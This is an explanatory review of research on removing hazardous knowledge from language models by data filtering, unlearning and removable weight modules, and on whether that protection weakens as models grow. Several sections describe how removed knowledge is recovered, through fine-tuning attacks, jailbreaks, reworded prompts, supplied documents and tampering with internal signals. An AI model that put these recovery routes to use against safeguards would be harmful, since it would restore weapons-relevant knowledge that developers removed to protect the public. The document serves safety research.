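# Whether removing knowledge from AI models protects less as their reasoning improves

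## What knowledge removal is and what it would mean for it to protect less

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave an artificial intelligence model without certain knowledge. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict text from a very large collection of it and that people then use to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers mainly want to remove knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, and the standard example is how to make biological and chemical weapons. Researchers disagree about whether removal keeps working as models get better at reasoning, and the answer depends partly on what counts as working.

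The research began with privacy. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces it to the "right to be forgotten" in European Union law, which lets a person ask a company to delete their data. A company can delete a row from a database, but it can't find a corresponding row in a trained model because training mixes the traces of every document into the same weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists this first among the reasons unlearning falls short of policymakers' hopes.

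Developers remove dangerous knowledge for a different reason, as a backup to other safeguards. They already train models to refuse harmful requests, and many run separate filters over what users type and what the model answers. Determined users get past both, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded so that the model complies anyway. If the model lacks the knowledge, a jailbreak can't extract it. The case for removal is stronger for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The company's filters run only on its own servers, users can train the refusals away, and, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can recall the copies. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training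 data.

The forget domain is the knowledge to remove, and the retain domain is the knowledge to keep. Much of the practical difficulty comes from separating the two, since designing a vaccine and designing a biological weapon require a lot of the same biology.

### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering means deleting or masking text on the forget domain before the model trains on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a fairly typical filter. It first flagged every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which left over 90% of the collection untouched. A small language model trained on expert-labelled examples then classified the flagged documents to determine which to drop. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself. A stricter variant skipped the classifier stage and dropped every flagged document, about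 8% of those in the main phase of training. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored each document for harmfulness and dropped those above a threshold, which they could move to trade safety against usefulness. Filters make mistakes in both directions, and a hazardous passage can sit inside an otherwise harmless document. A developer who finds a mistake late has to train again from the start or accept it.

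Unlearning means changing an already trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights so that the model gives a lower probability to texts from the forget domain. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this tends to ruin unrelated abilities too, so most versions add a second objective that preserves the model's old behaviour on the retain domain. Another method, representation misdirection, trains the model until hazardous text produces something close to random noise in its middle layers. Unlearning aims to match a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using far less compute. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that try to remove knowledge from methods that only try to suppress it in the output, and describes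 suppression as more practical because true removal is so hard to guarantee.

A newer family of methods confines knowledge of a topic to a marked set of weights, which the developer can then delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) does this during the original training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead moves the knowledge into removable parts of a finished model.

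Even a flawless removal method controls only what goes into a model's weights and can't guarantee what the model will produce. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose developer deletes every picture of Spiderman from the training data. The generator may still produce something that looks like Spiderman, because these systems can combine what they have learned into images that were not in their training data.

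### How a gap can refill

Removed knowledge can return in four ways, and they make very different demands on whoever wants it back.

Relearning is regaining the knowledge through further training that changes the weights. Researchers can measure how much text and computing it takes. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, about 13 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text undid a standard unlearning method, while a strictly filtered model needed 92 million to reach the same point. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker would be limited more by the supply of good text than by computing. They mention that a fairly harmless set of test materials on the subject cost its makers over $200,000.

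A model may also recall residual knowledge, meaning knowledge that removal left in the weights although the model no longer shows it readily. A reworded question, a few worked examples in the prompt, or longer reasoning before the answer may bring it out. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures this residue in models of up to 7 billion weights and finds that attacks succeeded more often on unlearned models that held more of it. Recall and relearning can be hard to tell apart in practice. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which a little further training on harmless, unrelated text restored the supposedly removed knowledge. That text did not contain the knowledge, so the model must still have had it.

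Rederivation means working out the removed knowledge from what the model still knows. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) give an example in *UnUnlearning*. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer then removes "tiger" perfectly. The model keeps "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras, and "cat" because it is harmless, so it still has all the concepts that define a tiger. In their version, a user describes the missing animal in the prompt and the model works from that description. In pure rederivation, the model would have to find the right combination unaided, which is much harder. Barez and colleagues make the same argument about real subjects, warning that a model may rebuild a lost ability by recombining harmless knowledge.

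The last way is to supply the information. A user pastes a document into the prompt, or the model finds one with a search tool, and the model then uses it through in-context learning (using information in the prompt, with no change to the weights). O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models used it well. The researchers also note that if a search tool can find the hazardous document, a person could have searched for it without the model. How much the model adds then depends on how hard the document is to understand and apply.

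Of the four, only relearning requires access to the weights, or at least to a service that lets customers train a company's model further. The other three work in an ordinary chat window, though someone who holds the weights can also extract a residue by, for example, tampering with the model's internal signals while it runs. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore prevent almost all relearning and monitor users' conversations for the other three, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Attackers can also combine methods. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, withstood further training followed by a supplied document.

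### What "stronger" can mean

People who say that removal will fail on stronger models may mean any of three things by "stronger". The model may have more parameters (weights), belong to a newer generation, or do more reasoning at answer time, writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Bengio and colleagues credit recent progress to a mixture of larger training runs, better training after the initial phase, and more computing at answer time.

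Experiments that vary model size are the cleanest, because a laboratory can train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes with the same recipe and compare them. Cost keeps the models fairly small, though. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and left the effect of scale to later work, and the Wikipedia model of Shilov and colleagues had 254 million. Besides reasoning better, larger models learn more from each example, so they may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. If protection fell as size increased, leaky filters could explain the drop even if better reasoning played no part.

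Comparing generations of models can show what real systems do, but it is much worse at showing why. Many things change at once between generations, including the training data and the tools, and outsiders seldom get an unfiltered version to compare against. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

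Reasoning at answer time is the easiest of the three to isolate, because an experimenter can let the same model reason for longer or shorter without changing its weights. If the model has no documents or tools, anything it gains from longer reasoning must come from knowledge already in the weights, either recalled directly or used to rederive the answer. This test cannot show whether a bigger or newer model would have more knowledge in its weights to draw on.

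### Measuring protection

The natural way to measure how much removal protects is to compare the treated model with its unfiltered twin, a model identical to it except that nothing was removed. The protection gap is the twin's success rate on a task minus the treated model's. Chen and colleagues trained such pairs on equal numbers of examples, so that the filtered model would not perform worse merely because it had less training data.

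Anthropic's headline result can be correctly described as a drop of 2.9 points or a reduction of 33%, depending on the measure. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing alone would score 25% on a test with four options, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than a guesser, and filtering removed a third of that advantage. Anthropic reported the 33% figure.

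Comparing models of different strength makes the choice matter more. Take an invented task, on which guessing earns nothing, and three invented pairs of models:

| | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin succeeds | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Treated model succeeds | 5% | 20% | 85% |
| Protection gap | 15 points | 50 points | 10 points |
| Share of the twin's score that the treated model recovers | 25% | 29% | 89% |

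Removal protects more than three times as much at middling strength as at weak strength when measured by the protection gap, but very slightly less when measured by the share recovered. Meanwhile, the treated model's success rate rises from 5% to 20%. Someone who tracked only the gap would report that protection had improved, even though the absolute danger had quadrupled.

The gap is *u* × (1 − *r*), where *u* is the twin's success rate and *r* is the share of that rate the treated model recovers. This formula explains the odd pattern. A weak twin has a small *u*, so removal has little success to take away. From a weak twin to a middling one, *u* more than triples while *r* barely changes, so the gap grows. From middling to strong, *u* has little room left to rise, so the gap depends almost entirely on *r*.

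The middle column is also where removal would change the most decisions. Suppose a task becomes worrying once a model succeeds at it half the time. Both weak models fall below that threshold and both strong ones exceed it, so removal determines which side a model falls on only in the middling pair. "Middling" is relative to the task, so one model could be strong at an easy hazardous task and weak at a hard one.

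The 85% in the last column is an assumption. A strong treated model might just as well score 30%, which would leave a gap of 65 points, the widest in the table. The dispute is about whether real models look more like the first case or the second.

### The claim under test

Versions of the claim circulate among AI developers and safety researchers. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows.

1. Removal protects against a task by taking away knowledge that the task requires. By design it leaves the retain domain and general reasoning ability (skill at solving unfamiliar problems, as distinct from stored knowledge of a subject) roughly as they were.
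2. The treated model can still do the task if it refills the gap through relearning, recall of residual knowledge, rederivation, or information from a prompt or tool.
3. Stronger models refill gaps more fully than weaker ones, or at lower cost.
4. The unfiltered twin gains less from the same increase in strength, because it already has the knowledge and because no success rate can pass 100%.
5. Therefore, beyond some level of strength, the treated model catches up with its twin and the protection gap shrinks.
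6. The models that could do the most harm are, or soon will be, beyond that level.
7. Therefore the value of removal lies mostly in weaker models.

The third premise combines several claims. A model could get better at using a pasted document without becoming easier to retrain. A larger model might also recover removed knowledge that a smaller one could not, no matter how long the smaller one reasoned.

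## Filtering training data: how its effect changes with model size

Two research teams have trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, and both found that the filtered models fell further behind as size increased. If filtering protected less as reasoning improved, the filtered models should have caught up instead. However, the models were small, and both teams mainly measured how well they predict text, which tests knowledge far more than reasoning.

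### Keeping medicine out of six models

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew biology but no medicine. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to show measurable skill at anything truly dangerous. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, which makes roughly the best use of a given amount of computing.

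Rathi and Radford filtered out whole documents, and they also filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a blank marker, so the model doesn't receive it at all.

Token filtering can be more precise than document filtering because medical text is scattered across many pages and mixed with other text. About 77% of the pages contained at least one medical token, but the document filter flagged only 18% of pages, and about half the tokens on those pages were unrelated to medicine. Document filtering therefore discards a lot of harmless text and leaves some medical text behind. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on English pages in 2019, picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in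 them. In a comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced the model's grasp of medicine as much as document filtering did, but harmed its grasp of biology less.

They measured the damage by loss, which is roughly how badly a model predicts each next token of a text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical articles. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's training compute divided by that estimate. The slowdown grew with model size for both document and token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal.

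These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Under this recipe, doubling a model's size also doubles its training text, so compute grows with the square of size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any in the series. The estimate comes from a line through the unfiltered models' results, so the 7,000 seems to depend on extending that line below the smallest model. The whole series spans a factor of only about 900 in compute, so the slowdown is safely above 900, but its exact size is less certain.

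Loss also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, as Rathi and Radford point out, because the method switches off training on the same kind of token that the test scores. They therefore tested their largest models on real questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the US licensing exam, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. On health questions that people commonly type into search engines, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, as judged by another language model. Document filtering reduced correct answers less. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started writing about temperature, and one wrote that a cold typically occurs below 40°F.

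The exam results can't show a trend because only the largest models took the exams. Smaller unfiltered models did so badly that filtering had nothing to take away, so we should expect the protection gap to widen at this end of the range even if removing knowledge protects less as reasoning improves.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Their explanation is that a model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones in order to refuse, which is easy when the filter has been thorough.

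### Why the slowdown grows

As training compute C rises, a model's loss tends to fall along a power law:

L = A × C^(−α)

Here A sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast the loss falls. Rathi and Radford found that the loss of filtered models on medical text also follows a power law, B × C^(−β), where β is smaller than α.

To find the slowdown, suppose an unfiltered model needs compute U to match a filtered model that used compute C. Then A × U^(−α) = B × C^(−β), and solving for U gives:

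U = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α)

The slowdown is C divided by U:

C/U = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Since β is smaller than α, the exponent on C is positive, and the slowdown grows for as long as both power laws hold. With illustrative values of α = 0.05 and β = 0.04, the exponent is 0.2, so 100 times more compute multiplies the slowdown by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. The table shows an invented pair of models with these exponents, in which the filtered model starts with a loss 20% above its twin's.

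| Training compute | Unfiltered model's loss | Filtered model's loss | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 242 |

The slowdowns are much larger than the differences in loss because loss falls so slowly with compute that closing even a small gap takes a great deal of extra compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss only 56% higher than the twin's.

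The filtered model's loss falls in every row, which matters more for safety than the last column does. With 100 times the compute, the filtered model predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered model did at the start. Each further hundredfold increase in compute improves its predictions as much as a fortyfold increase would improve the unfiltered model's. If some fixed level of skill is dangerous, filtering under these assumptions only delays models from reaching it, though the delay keeps growing.

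The real loss curve might have a floor, which a pure power law can't represent. Some facts, such as the name of a particular drug, can't be guessed from other text, so a filtered model's loss could level off above a value that the unfiltered model easily gets below. The slowdown would then grow faster than the formula predicts, and the filtered model would never reach that value. Six fairly small models are probably not enough to show whether the curve has a floor.

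The derivation assumes the smaller exponent without explaining it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) speculate that a small model improves on specialist text mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. They suggest that larger models have already learned most of this, so a growing share of their improvement comes from learning the specialist subject, which a filtered model can't learn from other text. If they're right, the gap widens mainly because the twin has more specialist knowledge that filtering would remove.

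### An "off switch" at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and working with Anthropic, were developing a cheaper substitute for filtering, which normally requires a developer to train two models to get one with virology knowledge and one without. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small block of extra weights to each layer for every sensitive domain. Training on text from a domain always updates that domain's block but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the block after training removes most of the model's knowledge of that domain. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, its article for a general audience, that it has not used GRAM in any production model.

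To compare the substitute with actual filtering, Roland and colleagues also trained filtered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Four specialist domains together supplied about 1% of the text. For this comparison, the filter kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of its training run that the model's unfiltered twin had needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that filtering achieved nothing, and lower ratios mean more thorough removal. They then fine-tuned each filtered model (trained it further) on about half a million tokens from each removed domain and scored it again. The ratios below are theirs, and the last column is calculated from the data sizes they give.

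| Parameters | Ratio after filtering | Ratio after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning text as a share of the domain's text in the twin's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

Filtering removed more at each step up in size. GRAM's results were close to filtering's throughout, and both ended at 0.42. The results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues note that the ratios are relative to a twin and that the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which also follows from the algebra.

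The fine-tuning column looks even more encouraging but deserves less weight, because the amount of attack text stayed fixed while everything else grew. The attack text amounted to more than a fifth of what the twin had seen on the subject for the smallest model, but only a five-hundredth for the largest. Roland and colleagues say that this falling share makes the trend expected. The column does show that an attacker with only half a million tokens gets very little out of the larger models.

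A ratio of 0.42 is a slowdown of about 2.4 times, far below Rathi and Radford's figures of 30 and 7,000. The two teams calculate the slowdown differently, and Roland and colleagues removed much less text. Each domain made up about a quarter of one percent of their training text, so even the unfiltered model had learned only a little about it. Their ratio is also an average over domains that varied widely. In the GRAM model with 800 million parameters and only the virology block left on, the ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Knowing other programming languages evidently helps a model little with Lisp, at least by this measure, but much of what helps it predict a cybersecurity paper seems to come from ordinary text about computers. No filter can remove that text without damaging the retain domain, and Anthropic lists this entanglement as the deeper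 open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

### Training the knowledge back in

To test relearning, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each treated model on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model, and recorded the compute this took as a share of the compute used in the original training. Larger models needed a smaller share. This is the one result from the filtering experiments that favours the claim, since it means that stronger models need relatively less compute to regain the missing knowledge.

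The absolute amount of compute an attacker needs may still have risen. Training the largest model took about 900 times as much compute as training the smallest, so even if the share of training compute the attacker needs fell a hundredfold, the absolute amount would be nine times higher. The absolute amount matters to an attacker with a fixed budget, while the share matters to a company deciding whether to fine-tune the model or train its own from scratch.

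For comparison, unfiltered models were put through an unlearning method called representation misdirection (RMU). As model size increased, RMU's resistance to retraining fell faster than filtering's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model took 1.5 times as much text to retrain as the unlearned one, the loss-masked model 3 times as much and the token-removal model 13 times as much. Before retraining, the unlearned model had seemed to have the least medical knowledge, with a loss on medical text about three times the token-removal model's, but most of that extra loss disappeared within a couple of training steps.

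O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest filtered models that have faced a serious fine-tuning attack, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. The filtering targeted biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half the questions correctly on a four-option test of that knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on the test, with no measurable loss in other abilities. They then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

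Those 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of what the models had trained on. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens to retrain their far smaller, strictly filtered Wikipedia model, or 2.5% of its training text. The comparison is loose because the subjects, filters and tests all differ, but it fits Rathi and Radford's pattern, in which larger models need more retraining in absolute terms and possibly much less as a share of their original training.

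Anthropic's filtering of weapons data adds little on this point. Chen and colleagues report results for a single model size, which they describe only as medium, and leave fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their one-third reduction was also far smaller than the one Rathi and Radford achieved. This is probably in part because Chen and colleagues were removing a narrow set of hazardous text from chemistry and biology that they wanted to keep, whereas Rathi and Radford could remove a whole profession's writing.

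### What the filter misses

A larger model may learn more from each document that a filter misses. It also trains on more text, so a filter with a constant error rate lets more of the forget domain through. In Roland and colleagues' experiments, each domain had about 2.4 million tokens at the smallest model size and about 250 million at the largest. A filter that misses 1% would leave 24,000 tokens at the smallest size and 2.5 million at the largest. Shilov and colleagues point to experiments on data poisoning, in which attackers plant bad documents in the training text. The number of planted documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If forget-domain text works the same way, larger models need more accurate filters to get the same protection.

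Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some of their filter's labels, on models up to 521 million parameters. When the filter was good, a small increase in the error rate removed a large part of the slowdown, but it removed much less when the filter was already bad. The filter was also about ten times less effective when it was switched on only after 40% of training. In a separate test at 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, so half the specialist text was treated as ordinary text. The filtered model's ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.50 for a fully labelled filter at the same size in the main comparison.

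Rathi and Radford's best token filter disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, yet the slowdown grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models therefore gained less from the text the filter missed than models of the same size gained from training on all the data.

A developer with a mediocre filter can also set it to remove any text that might contain the unwanted knowledge. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed and found that aggressive filters did better as models grew. Such a filter removes nearly all the medical text and much of the other text, but a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. Performance on harmless subjects still drops, so the developer has to pay for a larger model to get the same general quality.

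A detector that is accurate on a test set may not work well as a filter. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting hazardous text, and the most accurate was prompting a large commercial model. When they added that detector as a second filtering stage, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the documents they generated to test the detectors were too unlike real web pages. Rathi and Radford, who could check against real pages, found that better classifiers did make better filters.

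Unlike filtering, confining knowledge to removable weights can limit what a model retains from missed text, and this seems to work better in larger models. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would have to see to learn as much as the treated model retained, divided by the amount left unlabelled. In one case the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and retained what an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses.

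Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At the largest size it stayed between 0.5% and 2%, even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The labelled stories teach the model to handle Spanish in the marked weights, and the unlabelled ones then mostly update those same weights. GRAM showed the same advantage in the test with half the labels hidden, with a ratio of 0.60 compared with 0.85 for filtering. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, reaching the same general knowledge took about 6% more compute. The leakage trend is promising but preliminary, because two languages are much easier to tell apart than two branches of biology and a model with 64 million parameters is very small.

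### Filters that aim at quality

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) seems at first to contradict these findings. It studies quality filtering, which developers routinely use to remove spam, repetition and pages in the wrong language from web text. The researchers took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 50% and 2% of it. They then trained models from 15 million parameters upward for as long as it took to get the best results from each version. The smallest models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw sample when trained long enough. For the entire archive of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers predict that using no filter could become the best choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations.

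A quality filter is meant to improve the model in general, and it fails once the model can learn something useful from bad pages. A knowledge-removal filter is meant to make the model worse at one subject. If a large model would learn more from the discarded text than a small one, then removing all the medical text should reduce the large model's medical knowledge more, which is what Rathi and Radford found.

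The paper does give two reasons for caution about removal. First, Mohri and colleagues study a future in which compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so developers would want to keep the harmless pages that an aggressive filter discards. Second, large models can learn from scraps of information. When Mohri and colleagues added web pages whose words they had shuffled into random order, larger models that trained long enough improved. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "France" together, and a big enough model can use that. These gains came after many passes over the same text. Roland and colleagues' models made only one pass over theirs, so their trend doesn't show what repeated training on the few pages a filter missed would do.

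### Small models that answer at once

Anthropic did not disclose the size of its model. In the rest of these removal experiments, the largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest in experiments that compared models of different sizes had 5 billion. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse in much larger models.

The models also had no chance to reason. Roland and colleagues tested theirs right after initial training, before the stages that teach a model to follow instructions or work through a problem. O'Brien and colleagues also skipped formal instruction training. Rathi and Radford did train their largest models to answer questions, but those models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Loss leaves even less room for reasoning, since it measures the probability a model gives to the next token immediately, with no intermediate steps. A filtered model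 that could work out a missing fact by reasoning at length would score no better on it than one that couldn't. The widening gap is therefore good evidence about what filtered models have stored, up to a few billion parameters, but almost no evidence about what a stronger model could rederive.

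## Unlearning after training: whether larger models forget more easily and for longer

Larger models seem to forget roughly as readily as smaller ones when tested right after unlearning, and they lose less of their other knowledge. It is much less clear whether the forgetting lasts, because most studies that vary model size don't try retraining the model afterward, and most retraining studies cover only one or two sizes.

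### Why spare capacity could help

*How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) found that, in image classifiers, unlearning usually worked best in the networks with the most capacity. This is surprising because overparameterised networks, which have enough capacity to fit every training example, including odd or mislabelled ones, tend to memorise individual examples, and that ought to make the examples hard to remove.

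They used two standard collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10, with 10 kinds of object, and Tiny ImageNet, with 200. They varied the width of each network (roughly, the number of units in each layer) across 13 or 21 values. They used five unlearning methods to remove between 200 and 1,000 training pictures, and tuned each method separately for each width so that no network was tested with settings chosen for another. This took more than 64,000 unlearning runs.

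Alon and Dar considered two aims for unlearning. For privacy, an outsider who sees how well the network handles a picture shouldn't be able to tell whether the network has forgotten it or was never trained on it. For bias removal, the network should stop giving a forgotten picture the label it learned, as a developer would want if the label were wrong. Networks that had fitted at least 99.9% of their training pictures usually came closest to each aim while staying accurate on new pictures. Networks that had failed to fit more than 10% made only small gains.

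To find out why, Alon and Dar took 300 flat slices through the space of possible pictures, each passing through three training pictures, one of which the network was supposed to forget. They compared the network's labels before and after unlearning at 2,500 points on each slice. In wide networks, the labels tended to change close to the forgotten picture and stay the same further away. A narrow network has less capacity to make such a local correction, so removing one picture is more likely to change how the network labels the others.

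The pattern had exceptions. One method that uses only the pictures to keep failed to remove bias from wide networks, which had memorised the bad labels. Some narrow networks also scored well on privacy even though unlearning had changed them little, because they had never memorised the pictures to be forgotten.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) explain in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that extra capacity also makes successful unlearning harder to define. If many settings of the weights fit the retained data perfectly, the original weights are among them, so a rule that accepted any model that fits the retained data would accept one that had forgotten nothing.

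A toy model that predicts w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights, shows the difficulty. The example to keep has inputs (1, 1) and answer 2, and the example to forget has inputs (1, 0) and answer 3. Training on both gives the weights (3, −1), which fit both exactly. But any two weights that add up to 2, including these, fit the example to keep. Block and colleagues choose the simplest model that fits the retained data, where "simplest" can mean the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that gives (1, 1), which predicts 1 for the forgotten input and retains no trace of the 3.

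Gradient ascent can't get from (3, −1) to (1, 1). At (3, −1), the error on both examples is zero and so is its slope, so a method that follows the slope has no direction to move in. Block and colleagues prove that when the fit is perfect, a class of such methods only adds random noise to the weights. Their own method looks for the simplest model it can reach by moving the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave predictions on the retained data unchanged. In the toy case, it would lower w₁ and raise w₂ by the same amount until it reached (1, 1).

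Alon and Dar's good results don't contradict this proof, because the proof requires a perfect fit. A classifier can label every training picture correctly and still be slightly less than certain, so the loss still has a slope for unlearning to follow. Large language models are much further from a perfect fit, since they see most of their text only a few times and still predict much of it badly. They come close mainly on small sets of text that researchers train them on repeatedly. Many unlearning tests use that kind of text, so overparameterisation may affect their results more than it would affect unlearning in a real product.

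### What larger language models memorise

On one such test, larger language models start with more to forget. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They measured how closely each model's answers matched the wording of the correct ones, using both the original questions and reworded versions. Both scores rose with the number of parameters along a power law. The exponent was 0.269 for the original questions, which test exact memorisation, and 0.111 for the reworded ones, which come closer to testing knowledge. A model ten times larger would score about 1.9 times as high on the original questions but only 1.3 times as high on the reworded ones. Neither score can exceed 1, and exact memorisation was already close to that limit at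 7 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue for long.

Di Gennaro and colleagues then made each model unlearn a tenth of the questions. Forgetting ended at a similar level at every size, for both wordings, while the larger models kept more of their other knowledge. Their own method could produce similar forgetting by design, since it stops once the correct words no longer stand out among the model's most likely alternatives. But SimNPO, an older method without that stopping rule, produced the same pattern. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) gives a smaller example. It combines forgetting and retained ability into one score out of 1. On three versions of TOFU, a method called PDU scored 0.69 to 0.80 at 1 billion parameters and 0.74 to 0.86 at 3 billion.

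But direct questions can miss knowledge that remains, and they seem to miss more in larger models. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. About a sixth of the people appeared ten times as often as the rest. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, after which the models could correctly answer about 80% of questions about the other half.

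The researchers then trained the models to unlearn some of the people, using only the questions. They tested the result by asking questions and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about a person's employer fell below 20% for both frequent and rare people, but accuracy at completing the biographies stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent people than for the rare ones. Training the models to reply "I don't know" was even less effective, since they could still complete at least 98% of the biographies.

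With gradient ascent, the results of the two tests differed more as the models grew. Larger models stopped answering the questions but could complete more of the biographies. This may come from the same flexibility that Alon and Dar saw in wide networks. The goal with the image classifiers was a change confined to the forgotten pictures, but a similarly narrow change to a language model can stop it answering one type of question without removing the fact.

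Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could count how often a country and its capital, for instance, appeared close together. Common facts were again harder to unlearn. Even when the model stopped naming the capital, it still rated the correct answer as true almost as strongly as before.

Newer models usually train on more text, so a given fact appears more often in their training data. That could make unlearning harder even if the models reasoned no better. The effect would probably be uneven within a hazardous subject, because the specialised facts that a developer most wants to remove tend to be rare, while the textbook facts that would help someone reconstruct them are common.

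### From a photograph to a field of knowledge

Forgetting a photograph or an invented author requires removing much less than forgetting a subject. A network that has forgotten 200 photographs of ships can still recognise ships because it learned from thousands of others. That is ideal for privacy, but it would be a failure for knowledge removal.

Unlearning facts about invented authors is only slightly closer to the real problem. Each fact appears in a few short answers, no other text implies it, and nothing else the model has learned depends on it. Medical facts, by contrast, support one another and overlap with the biology a developer wants to keep.

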